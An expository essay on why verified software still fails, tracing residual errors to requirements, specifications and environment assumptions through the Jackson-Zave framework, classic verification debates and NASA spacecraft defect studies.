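# Requirements and specification errors as the main failures left after software verification

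## What a proof about software covers

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of how the program must behave. A separate program, called a proof checker, confirms each step of the proof. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that a proof covers all possible inputs, while testing checks only finitely many.

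Engineers have verified systems that people use, including seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Verified systems can still fail. A failure after verification is a residual failure, and its cause must be something the proof did not cover. To find the cause, one has to distinguish what people need, what they wrote down, and what they assumed about the world.

### From the requirement to the specification

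A requirement is what people need the system to achieve in the world. They usually state it in ordinary language, and it need not mention software. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, software researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a framework that relates requirements to specifications. Zave says it reached its mature form in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In that framework, requirements concern only the environment, which is the part of the world the project is supposed to change. The computer and its software together form the machine.

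*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The two requirements are that nobody should enter without paying and that anybody who has paid should be allowed in. The software cannot act on the first requirement directly, because the computer receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. The specification can refer only to these four signals.

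Getting there takes some facts about turnstiles. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. And a visitor cannot push the barrier while it is locked. Suppose now that the software keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. Then at every moment

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and nobody has entered without paying. The first inequality holds because of the way the mechanism works. The second is the software's job, though it too depends on the lock working, and on the lock engaging before the next visitor can push.

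Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general pattern as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢, which logicians happen to call a turnstile, means that the right side follows logically from the left. E describes how the world is whatever the machine does, while S and R describe how people want it to be. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, lists statements of the first kind as domain knowledge or domain assumptions. They belong to a broader class, environment assumptions: whatever the argument takes for granted about hardware, operating system, network, compiler or users.

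E can be false even when the derivation is flawless. Van Lamsweerde gives an example in *From Worlds to Machines*. A car's software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when a driver presses the accelerator to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the software can release the brake when nobody wants to drive away, while doing exactly what its specification states.

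### From the specification to the program

A second step leads from the specification to the code. Jackson and Zave compare the two: the steps from requirement to specification rest on properties of the environment, and the steps from specification to program rest on properties of the computer. With P for the program and M for the platform it runs on, the second step has the same shape as the first:

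M, P ⊢ S

Together, the two imply that the program, on its platform and in its environment, brings about the requirement. Van Lamsweerde adds an easily overlooked condition, that all the statements on the left must be consistent with one another. Otherwise, they would imply any conclusion, including the requirement.

A program proof covers only the second step and establishes nothing about R. If the proof succeeds and the platform behaves as M describes, the code has no implementation faults, which are places where it departs from its specification. Testing cannot establish this for a program with unlimited inputs.

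Engineers can sometimes prove the first step too, at least as a matter of logic, by writing E and R in a formal language and having a checker confirm that R follows from E and S. The checker cannot confirm that E is true of the actual turnstile. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) distinguishes proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which is empirical. Its example is a traffic light that never shows green in both directions. This prevents collisions only if cars work and drivers obey the light, and nobody proves that drivers will obey it.

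The platform M raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The boundary between the machine and its environment depends on what is being built. Jackson points out that for developers of an operating-system kernel, the environment is the rest of the computer and the programs that run on it, while for the author of an application, the kernel is part of the platform. In either case, the proof relies on assumptions about these other parts of the system.

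Verified code usually connects to the operating system or the network through a shim, a thin layer of unverified code that passes data between them. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, lists the shim, the operating system, the verification tools and the specification among the unverified parts on which a verified system depends. These parts belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. The specification is included because the proof takes it as given.

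### A sorting routine

The specification of a single routine usually has two parts, which *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines in the standard way. The precondition describes what must be true of the input. The postcondition describes how the input and the output must relate. A routine f meets its specification if, for every input x,

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, f(x))

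or in words: whenever the precondition holds of x, the postcondition holds of x and the result.

A routine that sorts a list of numbers into increasing order should work on any list, so it needs no precondition. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning that no number in it is larger than the one after it. Every correct sorting routine satisfies this, but so does a routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A verifier will correctly accept that routine, because the specification describes only the output and doesn't relate it to the input.

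The fix is to add "and holds the same elements as the input". But if "the same elements" means only that every number in one list also occurs in the other, a routine that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] still passes. Standard definitions therefore require each element to occur the same number of times before and after. *Loop invariants* (2012) uses this requirement, and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) combines it with increasing order in its definition for the proof assistant Rocq.

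For a list of numbers, these two clauses allow exactly one output per input, but they don't limit the running time. A routine could generate orderings of the list one by one until it reached the sorted one, and it would still meet the specification. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, and generating them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. If the requirement includes a time limit, the specification needs another clause to state it.

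"The output is in order" is a weak specification because incorrect programs can also satisfy it. Lahiri discusses another, which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The routine was supposed to return the elements that two arrays have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The correction replaced one "implies" with "if and only if", so that the result also had to include every common element.

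An overly restrictive precondition can also make a proof uninformative. If a sorting specification keeps the full postcondition, with order and equal counts, but adds the precondition "the input is already in order", a routine that returns its input unchanged meets the specification. The proof is valid, but it gives no information about any list that someone would want to sort. In the formula above, the implication is true whenever Pre(x) is false, whatever f does. If the precondition contradicts itself, for instance by requiring a list to be empty and to have at least one element, no input qualifies and every routine meets the specification.

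Most restrictions are milder than this. *Loop invariants* gives a sorting contract that requires a non-empty array indexed from 1, and describes this as a simplification that is easy to remove. While the requirement remains, a caller who passes an empty array gets no guarantee.

A specification can also go wrong if its author works backwards from the code. A misled specification copies the behaviour of faulty code instead of stating the requirement. For example, a faulty sorting routine might discard repeated numbers. If someone reads the code and specifies that the output is in order and holds each distinct number once, the proof succeeds despite the fault.

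The verifier reports no error in any of these cases. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) demonstrates this. In separate attempts at one program, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. The verifier passed the program against all three, and only test cases with known answers exposed the two bad ones.

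### Four places where an error can remain

Suppose the turnstile software is finished and the proof has gone through. Something can still be wrong in four places.

1. The requirement. Suppose the zoo had asked for payments and entries to alternate strictly, one coin and then one visitor. Jackson and Zave's customer does not want this, because it would inconvenience teachers who bring groups of children. Software that enforced strict alternation would meet the stated requirement and annoy every school party.
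2. The specification. For a similar turnstile at a public park, Godfrey and colleagues specify that if the number of coins exceeds the number of turns, the barrier is unlocked. Presumably they mean "if and only if". Read literally, the sentence leaves open what happens otherwise, and software that never locks the barrier satisfies it. This is a specification error, a place where the specification differs from the requirement because it is wrong, too weak, too strong or silent.
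3. An environment assumption. The same slides take for granted that nobody can jump the fence or burrow under it, that the power stays on, and that the coin slot never fills up.
4. The proof tools. The checker may contain a fault, or someone may have misused it. The MIT notes observe that Coq, the earlier name of Rocq, relies on an unproven core, and that its users can easily admit lemmas without proving them.

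The following sections keep these four apart because common summaries merge the first three. Jackson's own paper merges them when it attributes failures of correctly working software to "errors in the engineering of the system requirements", which includes needs nobody identified, needs somebody expressed badly and faulty reasoning about the environment. People also use "specification" in different senses. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar of specialists at which some participants used the word for a description of expected behaviour and others for nearly any software artefact, including code. The participants gave up on a definition and agreed to discuss the properties of specifications instead.

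False assumptions about the environment, specification errors and mistaken requirements should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. Measuring trains or disk drives will reveal a false assumption about how they behave. Measurement can't show whether a specification is right because, as Lahiri puts it, there is no oracle for its correctness other than the user. If the user has asked for the wrong thing, even a perfect match between specification and requirement won't correct the error.

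It is not always clear which kind of error caused a failure. One investigator might blame the handbrake failure on the false assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver wants to go, while another might blame the specification for leaving out the air conditioning. Van Lamsweerde's suggested repairs include an exception for the air conditioning and a separate release button, and the choice of repair can easily influence the diagnosis. An investigator can use the formula E, S ⊢ R to decide. If the specification would fail to secure the requirement even with every assumption true, the error is in the specification. If it would have secured the requirement had the assumptions been true, the error is in an assumption, as in the handbrake case. If the requirement holds and people still do not get what they need, the requirement itself is wrong. The test requires a list of the assumptions,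 which the investigator has to reconstruct if the developers never wrote one down.

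## The theoretical case that errors move to the specification

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. If this is true of software in general, the share should be even higher for verified software, because a proof removes faults from the code but leaves the requirements unchanged. However, that share can rise without any increase in the number of accidents caused by unsafe requirements.

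### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a system has 100 faults. Sixty are implementation faults, 25 are requirements faults (faults in the requirements or in the specification written from them), and 15 are false assumptions about the environment. The numbers are invented. A team then verifies the code and removes 57 of the implementation faults, or 95%. The other three survive, perhaps in a shim that the proof doesn't cover. That leaves 3 + 25 + 15 = 43 faults. Requirements faults have gone from 25% to 58% of the total, although there are still only 25 of them.

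With C, R and A for the numbers of code, requirements and assumption faults, and d for the fraction of code faults removed, the share afterwards is

R / (R + A + (1 − d)C)

As d approaches 1, the last term goes to zero and the share approaches R / (R + A), which is 62.5% here. This limit does not depend on how many code faults there were at the start.

So a high share of requirements faults after verification does not show that specifications are unusually bad. A more careful team might start with 80 code faults, 12 requirements faults and 8 false assumptions. The same verification would leave 4 + 12 + 8 = 24 faults. Half of them would be requirements faults, still a high share, even though this team made fewer than half as many requirements errors as the other team.

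Proof work can also expose faults in the specification, which the example so far ignores. People notice gaps when they have to write each clause precisely, and a proof attempt sometimes fails because the specification is wrong, as happened during the proof of seL4. Suppose the work exposes 10 of the 25 requirements faults. Then 33 faults remain and the requirements share is 45%, up from 25%, even though the number of requirements faults has fallen by 40%. To hold the share at 25%, the work would have to expose 19 of the 25.

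Proof work can also make the specification worse. When a proof fails because the code and the specification disagree, an engineer can change either one to make them agree. Suppose that in six of the 57 cases the engineer changes the specification to fit the faulty code, which produces a misled specification. Six implementation faults have then become specification errors.

| Case | Code | Requirements | Assumptions | Total | Requirements share |
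|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 25% |
| 95% of code faults removed | 3 | 25 | 15 | 43 | 58% |
| Also, 10 requirements faults exposed | 3 | 15 | 15 | 33 | 45% |
| Also, 19 requirements faults exposed | 3 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 25% |
| No requirements faults exposed, 6 code faults copied into the specification | 3 | 31 | 15 | 49 | 63% |

The percentages in the last column are similar for the team that left its specification alone (58%) and the team that corrupted it (63%), but the counts differ clearly.

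### Formal texts and informal intentions

The arithmetic assumes that a proof of the code cannot directly remove requirements faults. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave the argument for this in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They observed that a program is formal and the requirement behind it is informal, so the step from requirement to program must itself be informal.

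A proof relates formal statements to each other, so it cannot show that a program does what a customer has in mind. Someone can write the customer's intention as a specification in logic and use a checker to compare the program with it, but the specification may not match the intention. Adding a higher-level formal specification leaves the same problem, because that specification may not match the intention either.

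De Millo and colleagues, who called themselves antiformalists, had no complaint about an informal step and only wondered how the advocates of verification accounted for it. Their main objection was that nobody would read a program verification, because it is long and dull, so it couldn't earn anyone's trust. Mathematicians, by contrast, come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it, and find mistakes along the way, sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier given a real program would never return "VERIFIED".

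That prediction failed, as seL4 and CompCert show. The complaint about unread proofs also has a good answer in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). In it John McCarthy, one of the founders of program verification, pointed out that researchers had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and wanted computers to check them. Leslie Lamport, who had replied to the paper that made the complaint in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later credited that paper with excellent observations and wrong conclusions. He objected that it compared a reasonable engineering approach that ignores verification with a version of verification that only its most naive advocates held.

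The objection still applies to the specification. A proof checker can replace human readers of the proof, but someone still has to read the specification and compare it with what people need. If the specification is as long and dull as the proofs De Millo and colleagues described, there is little reason to expect anyone to read it carefully.

Another of their objections bears more directly on where errors go. They wrote that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if the two were "independently derived". In practice, when a program fails during development, engineers change either the program or the specification with the other in view. The last row of the table is an example. "Only" is too strong, because a program that meets a specification adapted to it still has the properties listed there, and a reader who finds those properties adequate can rely on them. But the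 proof loses its value as a comparison between two separate attempts at the same problem. The loss is greatest when one author, human or AI, writes both the program and the specification and puts the same misunderstanding into each.

### The missing moon

*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat discounted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

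According to Smith, designers start from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that concerns them, and write both the specification and the program in its terms. A proof shows that the specification and the program are compatible, but it doesn't show that the model fits the world, and Smith argued that nobody had a theory of that fit. Smith therefore wanted to drop the word "correctness" and call the result of a proof "relative consistency". The designers at Thule had not predicted the lunar reflection, so a formal specification would very likely have omitted it too, and Smith saw no reason to think that a proof would have revealed the problem.

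The same paper gives a smaller example, a program meant to factor a number C. Its specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14, because the specification didn't exclude 1. If the specification is changed to exclude 1, the next version of the program could still return −1 and −14.

Smith still thought it useful to try to construct a proof, because doing so forces people to set out their model explicitly and often exposes simple mistakes, even where the finished proof would not. This supports the rows of the table in which verification reduces requirements faults as well as code faults.

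Smith also asserted that inadequate models are where systems "so commonly fail", but he gave examples and no counts. He mentioned two other false alarms in American warning systems. One happened after an operator mounted a training tape on a machine that then went into service, and a faulty chip caused the other. Neither resulted from a coding error. Smith picked these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how common such failures are.

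### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer made the most sweeping claim in *Program verification* (1988), where he argued that algorithms are logical structures that people can verify deductively, but programs are causal models of those structures and cannot be verified that way. He wrote that verification, as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing how programs perform, was "not even a theoretical possibility". *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), the University at Buffalo's bibliography of the dispute, lists fourteen letters to the journal in response, including one signed by Leveson and nine other researchers.

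In the notation M, P ⊢ S, Fetzer's point is that M, the description of the platform, is an empirical claim. He is right, but his point concerns assumptions about the machine, so it does not support the idea that specification errors dominate.

Several replies accept the point but deny that much follows from it. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes a letter in which William Bevier and two co-authors argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter, and that denying any useful relation between them would make physical science impossible. Barwise himself considered program verification a branch of applied mathematics, whose theorems are about a model and deserve as much trust as the model does.

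Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. McCarthy came close to that position in describing the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on cases, but also listed the machine, its manual, the compiler, the verifier and the specification as things that could still be wrong.

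Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, gives a very short refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a program. Every program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so any program can be verified against it. The refutation works, but it relies on the weakest possible specification, which rules out no behaviour.

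Barwise separated program correctness from system correctness. In his view, models of computers are good because people built the machines and understand them. Models of users and their surroundings are much worse, because a good one might have to cover what a user believes about the program and how well they handle a mouse. If Barwise is right, most of the false assumptions behind failures of verified systems should concern people and their surroundings, and relatively few should concern processors.

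### What people still have to check

Nobody in this dispute refuted the argument about informal intentions. The best replies grant it and ask how much work it leaves.

One answer is that a specification can be much shorter than the code, and so easier to get right, because it has to state what the program should achieve but can leave out how. Smith's own example is a milk round, which can be specified in one sentence: make one delivery at each store and drive the shortest possible distance in total. The program has to work out the route. The difference in length is large wherever the method is harder to describe than the result, as in sorting, searching and scheduling. Even a short specification can be wrong, though, as the one-line factoring specification was twice.

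This answer fails when the requirement is itself a long list of cases. De Millo and colleagues cite the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification for it has to contain every rate, and the program has no clever method that the specification could omit. They say that specifications for real systems are often of the same order of magnitude as the systems. They report no measurements, but suppose people make six errors per thousand lines in programs and specifications alike. A program of 10,000 lines then has 60 errors. Its specification has three if it is 500 lines long, but 54 if it is 9,000 lines long.

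Even a 9,000-line specification can be useful if the people who wrote it are not the ones who wrote the program. An error in only one of the two will often make them inconsistent, so the proof fails and someone investigates. This check won't catch a specification so weak that faulty code also satisfies it, or one based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

Engineers can also prove general properties of the specification itself, before anyone writes a program. For a sorting routine, one such property is that each input allows only one output:

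Post(x, y) and Post(x, z) ⇒ y = z

The weak postcondition "the output is in order" fails this test because it allows both the empty list and [1, 2] for the input [2, 1]. But the mistaken specification that requires each distinct number to appear once passes, because it allows exactly one output for each input. Checking that the output is as long as the input catches this error. McCarthy recommended redundant specifications for this reason.

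McCarthy extends the idea with the example of an airport, where a landing-control program receives requests to land and clears each aeroplane after the previous one has left the runway. A specification of these inputs and outputs does not itself state that the aeroplanes land safely. Given a theory of how pilots and aeroplanes behave, an engineer may be able to prove that a program which meets the detailed specification will also make the landings safe. If the proof fails, the detailed specification may contain an error. This is the derivation E, S ⊢ R again, and it is most useful when R is short enough for people to judge at a glance. It still depends on pilots behaving as the theory predicts and on somebody thinking of R, and an author who forgot that 1 × 14 = 14 might also forget to check for it.

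The last reply is that a proof narrows what people must inspect. Reviewers can concentrate on the specification, the assumptions and the proof tools instead of considering every line of code under every input. Paulson reports what Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, still tests: code the proof assumes to be correct, unverified configurations, timing and performance, the kernel's behaviour together with user-level libraries, and whether the interface is what its designers intended. This list is short compared with testing a whole kernel, and its last item is a search for specification errors.

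Narrowing helps only if people then do the inspection, and De Millo and colleagues feared they would not. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. A team that reasons this way removes the safeguards that might have contained a specification error or a false assumption, so although fewer faults remain, each can do more damage.

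### What would count as evidence

These arguments do not establish how many errors remain or where they are. The most informative evidence would come from comparing two systems that do the same job for similar users, one verified and one not. Investigators would search both equally hard for faults, classify every fault by location using the same rule, and publish the counts. A record of one system's faults before and after verification would be nearly as informative, provided its requirements did not change in between.

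By this arithmetic, implementation faults should fall steeply in the verified system, while requirements faults stay level or fall slightly. That result would support the claim that most residual failures come from requirements, specifications and assumptions, but it would not show that verification makes specifications worse. Showing that would require the verified system to have a larger absolute number of specification errors than its unverified counterpart.

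It would count against the claim if investigators found many implementation faults in the code that the proof covers, which would point to problems in the proof tools or in assumptions about the compiler. It would also count against the claim if most residual failures came from ordinary coding mistakes in the shim and other unverified parts, because verifying more of the code would then help more than improving the specifications.

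The way people look for faults affects what they find. A tool that feeds random programs to a compiler and compares the results with those of other compilers will find coding mistakes, but it can't show that users needed a different language. Accident investigators start from harm to people, so they are well placed to notice a bad requirement but will never hear of a coding fault that did no damage. Counts of faults also can't be compared directly with counts of failures, because one fault may cause a hundred failures and another none.

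There are few verified systems and few known failures in them. If investigators attribute three of a system's five failures to the specification, the share is 60%. Reclassifying one failure changes the share to 40% or 80%, and two investigators might easily classify the handbrake case differently.

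## Defect records from spacecraft software

Space missions keep unusually detailed records of their software problems. When a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, in testing or in flight, engineers write a report and later add the cause and what they changed. Researchers who have sorted these reports by cause disagree. In some studies, most dangerous errors come from requirements and interfaces, but in another, more than half of the problems in orbit come from coding.

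The projects tested this software, but nobody had proved it correct. The records therefore show where faults arise before verification, which is only indirect evidence of the faults that would remain after a proof.

### Before launch

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors from Voyager and Galileo, two missions to the outer planets. Engineers had found the errors late in development, during integration and system testing. Lutz classified 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's, 54% of the total, as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

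Lutz traced each error back in three steps. She first identified the program fault, then the human mistake behind it, such as misunderstanding an interface specification. Finally, she looked for the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers.

At the first step, most of the errors look like ordinary programming mistakes. The largest group were what Lutz called behavioural faults, where a function existed but did not meet the functional requirements. They made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, according to a 2017 summary of the paper. In other cases the software left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or used the wrong value for a condition or limit. The rest were interface faults, where the software interacted incorrectly with another part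 of the system.

At the second step, Lutz found that most of the faults that didn't involve interfaces arose because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Interface faults usually arose from a misunderstanding between the developers and another team, often the systems engineers. At the third step, nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a requirement that nobody had written down. For interface faults, the common weaknesses included undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that never reached the programmers.

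Ten years later, Lutz and Mikulski wrote in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* that the most common causes of critical defects in the study were misunderstood interfaces and differences between documented and actual requirements. Such differences are specification errors, while a misunderstood interface is often a false assumption about the environment, such as how a piece of hardware responds to a command. The study therefore supports the view that dangerous errors come from outside the code, but not that they are all in the specification.

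The finding also applies specifically to dangerous errors. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase, so requirements would have looked less important if Lutz had pooled all 387 errors.

A later JPL study, Lutz and Mikulski's *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), gives a much lower figure for requirements. It examined 463 reports from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which launched in 2003. The project changed the flight software in response to 218 of these reports, and 46 of the 218 (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements. In one case, testing revealed a previously unknown requirement that a component wait at start-up until a motor had completed its first move. The share was nearly the same, 35 of 160 (22%), when Lutz and Mikulski had only the first 326 reports.

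The two studies cover different kinds of reports and count different things, so the drop from "most" to about a fifth does not show that JPL had become much better at requirements. The rover figure covers all testing reports, dangerous or not, because most of them had no severity rating at the time. In 1993, a programmer's misreading of an existing requirement counted as a requirements error. In 2004, Lutz and Mikulski looked for requirements that were new to the project and for misunderstandings by testers and operators, so the programmer's misreading would presumably have been recorded as an ordinary software correction.

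Testers and operators sometimes misunderstood software that was working as specified. JPL's forms record anything that surprises the person at the controls, so they include cases that a list of defects would omit. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them. The unit carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. On another spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. A proof would have confirmed the behaviour in both cases but would not have prevented the misunderstanding. Lutz and Mikulski found 26 testing reports in which the project changed nothing, although the same confusion could recur in flight.

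The contrary evidence comes from one large, safety-critical NASA mission with millions of lines of code in 21 components. In *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill analysed about 2,500 change requests from ten years of development and operation. Engineers filed a request when the software failed to meet a requirement, or would have failed if nobody had caught the fault. In every release, coding faults, requirements faults and data problems together accounted for 82% to 86% of the requests.

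Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012), in *Exploring the missing link*, traced 1,257 completed requests to the resulting corrections. Their percentages imply that requirements faults and coding faults each caused about a third of the total. For 59% of the requirements faults, the project changed only the requirements documents, which suggests that it usually caught these faults before writing the corresponding code. Nearly all the requests date from before release, so on this mission, too, requirements were a major source of error while the software was still on the ground.

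### In flight

The balance shifts after launch. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* covers the 189 most critical in-flight reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Of these, 44 required a change to the flight software, and the researchers sorted them by the type of change.

| Response to the anomaly | Reports |
|---|---|
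| Code corrected, design and requirements unchanged | 15 |
| New requirement added | 11 |
| Design logic corrected | 9 |
| Earlier software patch corrected | 2 |
| Existing emergency command sent | 1 |
| Correction judged too costly | 1 |
| Not classified | 5 |
| Total | 44 |

New requirements account for 25% of the reports and corrections to code alone for 34%. The sample is small, and classifying the remaining five reports could close the gap or double it. Even so, the data do not support the idea that requirements are the main source of critical software problems in flight.

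The 11 requirements cases surprised Lutz and Mikulski because nearly all involved missing requirements rather than wrong ones. Seven involved rare events that nobody had provided for. On one spacecraft, for example, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded the instruments and made it hard to determine the craft's position. In the other four, hardware had failed or did not perform as planned, and the engineers wrote new software to compensate. One project, for instance, added a function to the flight software to deal with a damaged solar panel that could not unfold properly.

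The solar panel case may not be a requirements error. Under the test based on E, S ⊢ R, the error was in an assumption, since the original software would have been adequate if the panel had unfolded. The debris case looks similar. By this test, around half of the 11 "missing requirements" are failed assumptions about hardware or surroundings, and a longer specification would have helped only if its author had foreseen those failures. Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better requirements work during development could have prevented these cases, though they thought that studying hazards and unlikely failures in advance was still worthwhile.

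Sometimes the project handled a new requirement without changing the software. Seven further critical reports led to a new rule for the operators. In one of these, a spacecraft had performed a manoeuvre twice because someone had loaded software into an area of memory that was in use. The project introduced a procedure to prevent this. In the notation above, this leaves S unchanged and adds to E the statement that operators will always follow the procedure. Other reports in the same database describe operators who had not followed procedures. Lutz and Mikulski advise changing the software instead where a mistake would have severe consequences.

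On the mission that Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill studied, about 75 of 2,500 change requests (3%) came from problems in orbit. Coding faults caused 53% of these. Coding, design and integration faults each made up a larger share of the in-orbit requests than of the requests from development and testing, while requirements faults and data problems each made up a smaller share. Safety-critical failures made up less than 9% of all requests, and coding faults caused almost half of them.

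Coding is therefore the most common single category in both sets of flight records. *Mars Code* (2014), an article about a Mars rover's software, similarly reports that basic coding and design errors were among the main concerns when the software's developers sorted anomalies from past space missions by root cause to decide what to guard against.

One plausible reason is that the projects removed faulty requirements more thoroughly before launch. Lutz and Mikulski draw this conclusion from their own two studies, in which requirements problems were common among the critical errors in testing, but the few that appeared in flight were all new requirements rather than corrections of old ones. There is a further hint in the other mission's records, where analysis, as opposed to running the software, found more faults than testing did in every category except coding. Testing found 50% of the coding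 faults and analysis found 39%. Some coding faults may well have got past the tests and appeared only when the software received an unusual input in orbit. If that is the explanation, a proof should remove these faults.

### Why the counts differ

The difference between testing and flight can't explain the whole disagreement. Lutz found that dangerous errors on Voyager and Galileo came mainly from requirements and interfaces, whereas coding caused almost half of the safety-critical failures on the other mission. At most 75 of those roughly 200 failures can have happened in orbit, so most must date from before launch, as Lutz's errors do.

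The two studies set very different thresholds for danger, however. Lutz's category of safety-related errors included 54% of all errors, while less than 9% of the other mission's requests counted as safety-critical. Requirements errors may be common among moderately dangerous problems and coding faults among the worst ones. Differences between the missions, or between the people who assigned the causes, could also explain the different results.

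The classification of the rover's motor fault depends on the method used. The component started too early because nobody had written a requirement for it to wait. In Lutz's three steps, this is first an omitted operation in the program, then a failure to recognise a requirement, and then perhaps a failure to document how the motor behaves at start-up. Lutz and Mikulski recorded it as a missing requirement. Under the third method, an analyst had to choose one cause from a list. An analyst who noticed only that the code lacked a delay might well have chosen "coding fault", and one who saw a problem between two parts of the system might have chosen "integration fault".

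The rule for that choice favoured requirements. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova explain that a coding error resulting from a missing requirement counted as a requirements fault, so a narrow definition of requirements faults does not explain the high figure for coding. But the rule works only if the analyst looks past the faulty code and finds the missing requirement. Unlike a form with a list of causes, Lutz's method required that search for every error.

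The studies also differed in who classified the reports. Lutz and Mikulski had worked on flight projects at JPL but had no part in testing or operating the spacecraft they studied. They each classified every report separately and then discussed their disagreements. On the other mission, the project's own analysts chose the causes, working at several sites on different parts of the software, and a joint panel reviewed the entries. The researchers then grouped the causes into broader types with help from project staff. Insiders know the code better than outsiders, but they are under pressure to get the problem fixed, and once they have found the line to change, they have less reason to ask why somebody wrote it. Nobody has measured how much this matters by having both groups classify the same reports.

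The criteria for recording a problem matter at least as much. A JPL report is filed when something surprises somebody. The other mission's requests are filed when something fails to conform to a requirement, so a system that met its requirements but was unhelpful to its operators would tend not to appear. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova also removed reports that the project had attributed to operator error, although these were only 2.8% of the total. A sample chosen this way will tend to understate mistaken requirements, and it excludes cases like that of the operator who did not know what "deploy" meant.

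JPL's data may overstate requirements errors because Lutz and Mikulski classified each anomaly by what the project changed in response. They point out that engineers did not always fix the thing that broke. The damaged solar panel counts as a software requirements anomaly because software was the only part engineers could still change. Similarly, when Deep Space 1, another of the seven spacecraft, lost the sensor it used to determine its orientation, engineers reprogrammed the on-board camera to take over. The need for that software arose when the sensor failed, so it would be odd to call its absence at launch an error.

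Corrections can be a poor guide to causes on the other mission too. In about 6% of the failures that its analysts attributed to coding faults, the project changed only the requirements documents. Project staff said that programmers had written the code as they went along, and someone later filed a request to make the requirements match it. This may have been sensible, since NASA missions often do things for the first time and the programmer may have understood the task better than whoever wrote the requirements. But if the code was wrong, the change made the requirements wrong too, and the records do not distinguish between the two cases.

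Accidents present the same difficulty. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, a review of more than two dozen mishaps, notes that it is sometimes hard to be certain that software was to blame at all.

### What a proof would have removed

As a rough calculation, if verification had prevented all 15 code problems and all nine design problems among the 44 critical in-flight reports, 20 reports would be left. The 11 with new requirements would then be 55% of the total instead of 25%.

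For the other mission, by the same reasoning, a proof that removed every coding fault that surfaced in orbit would have eliminated about 40 of the 75 problems. That is a good reason to verify such software, and requirements and assumptions could still account for most of the problems that remain. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that almost all serious software failures stem from requirements, at least for software that has only been tested. Coding faults make up only slightly more than half of the problems, and their share would fall below half if a second analyst moved three or four of them to another category.

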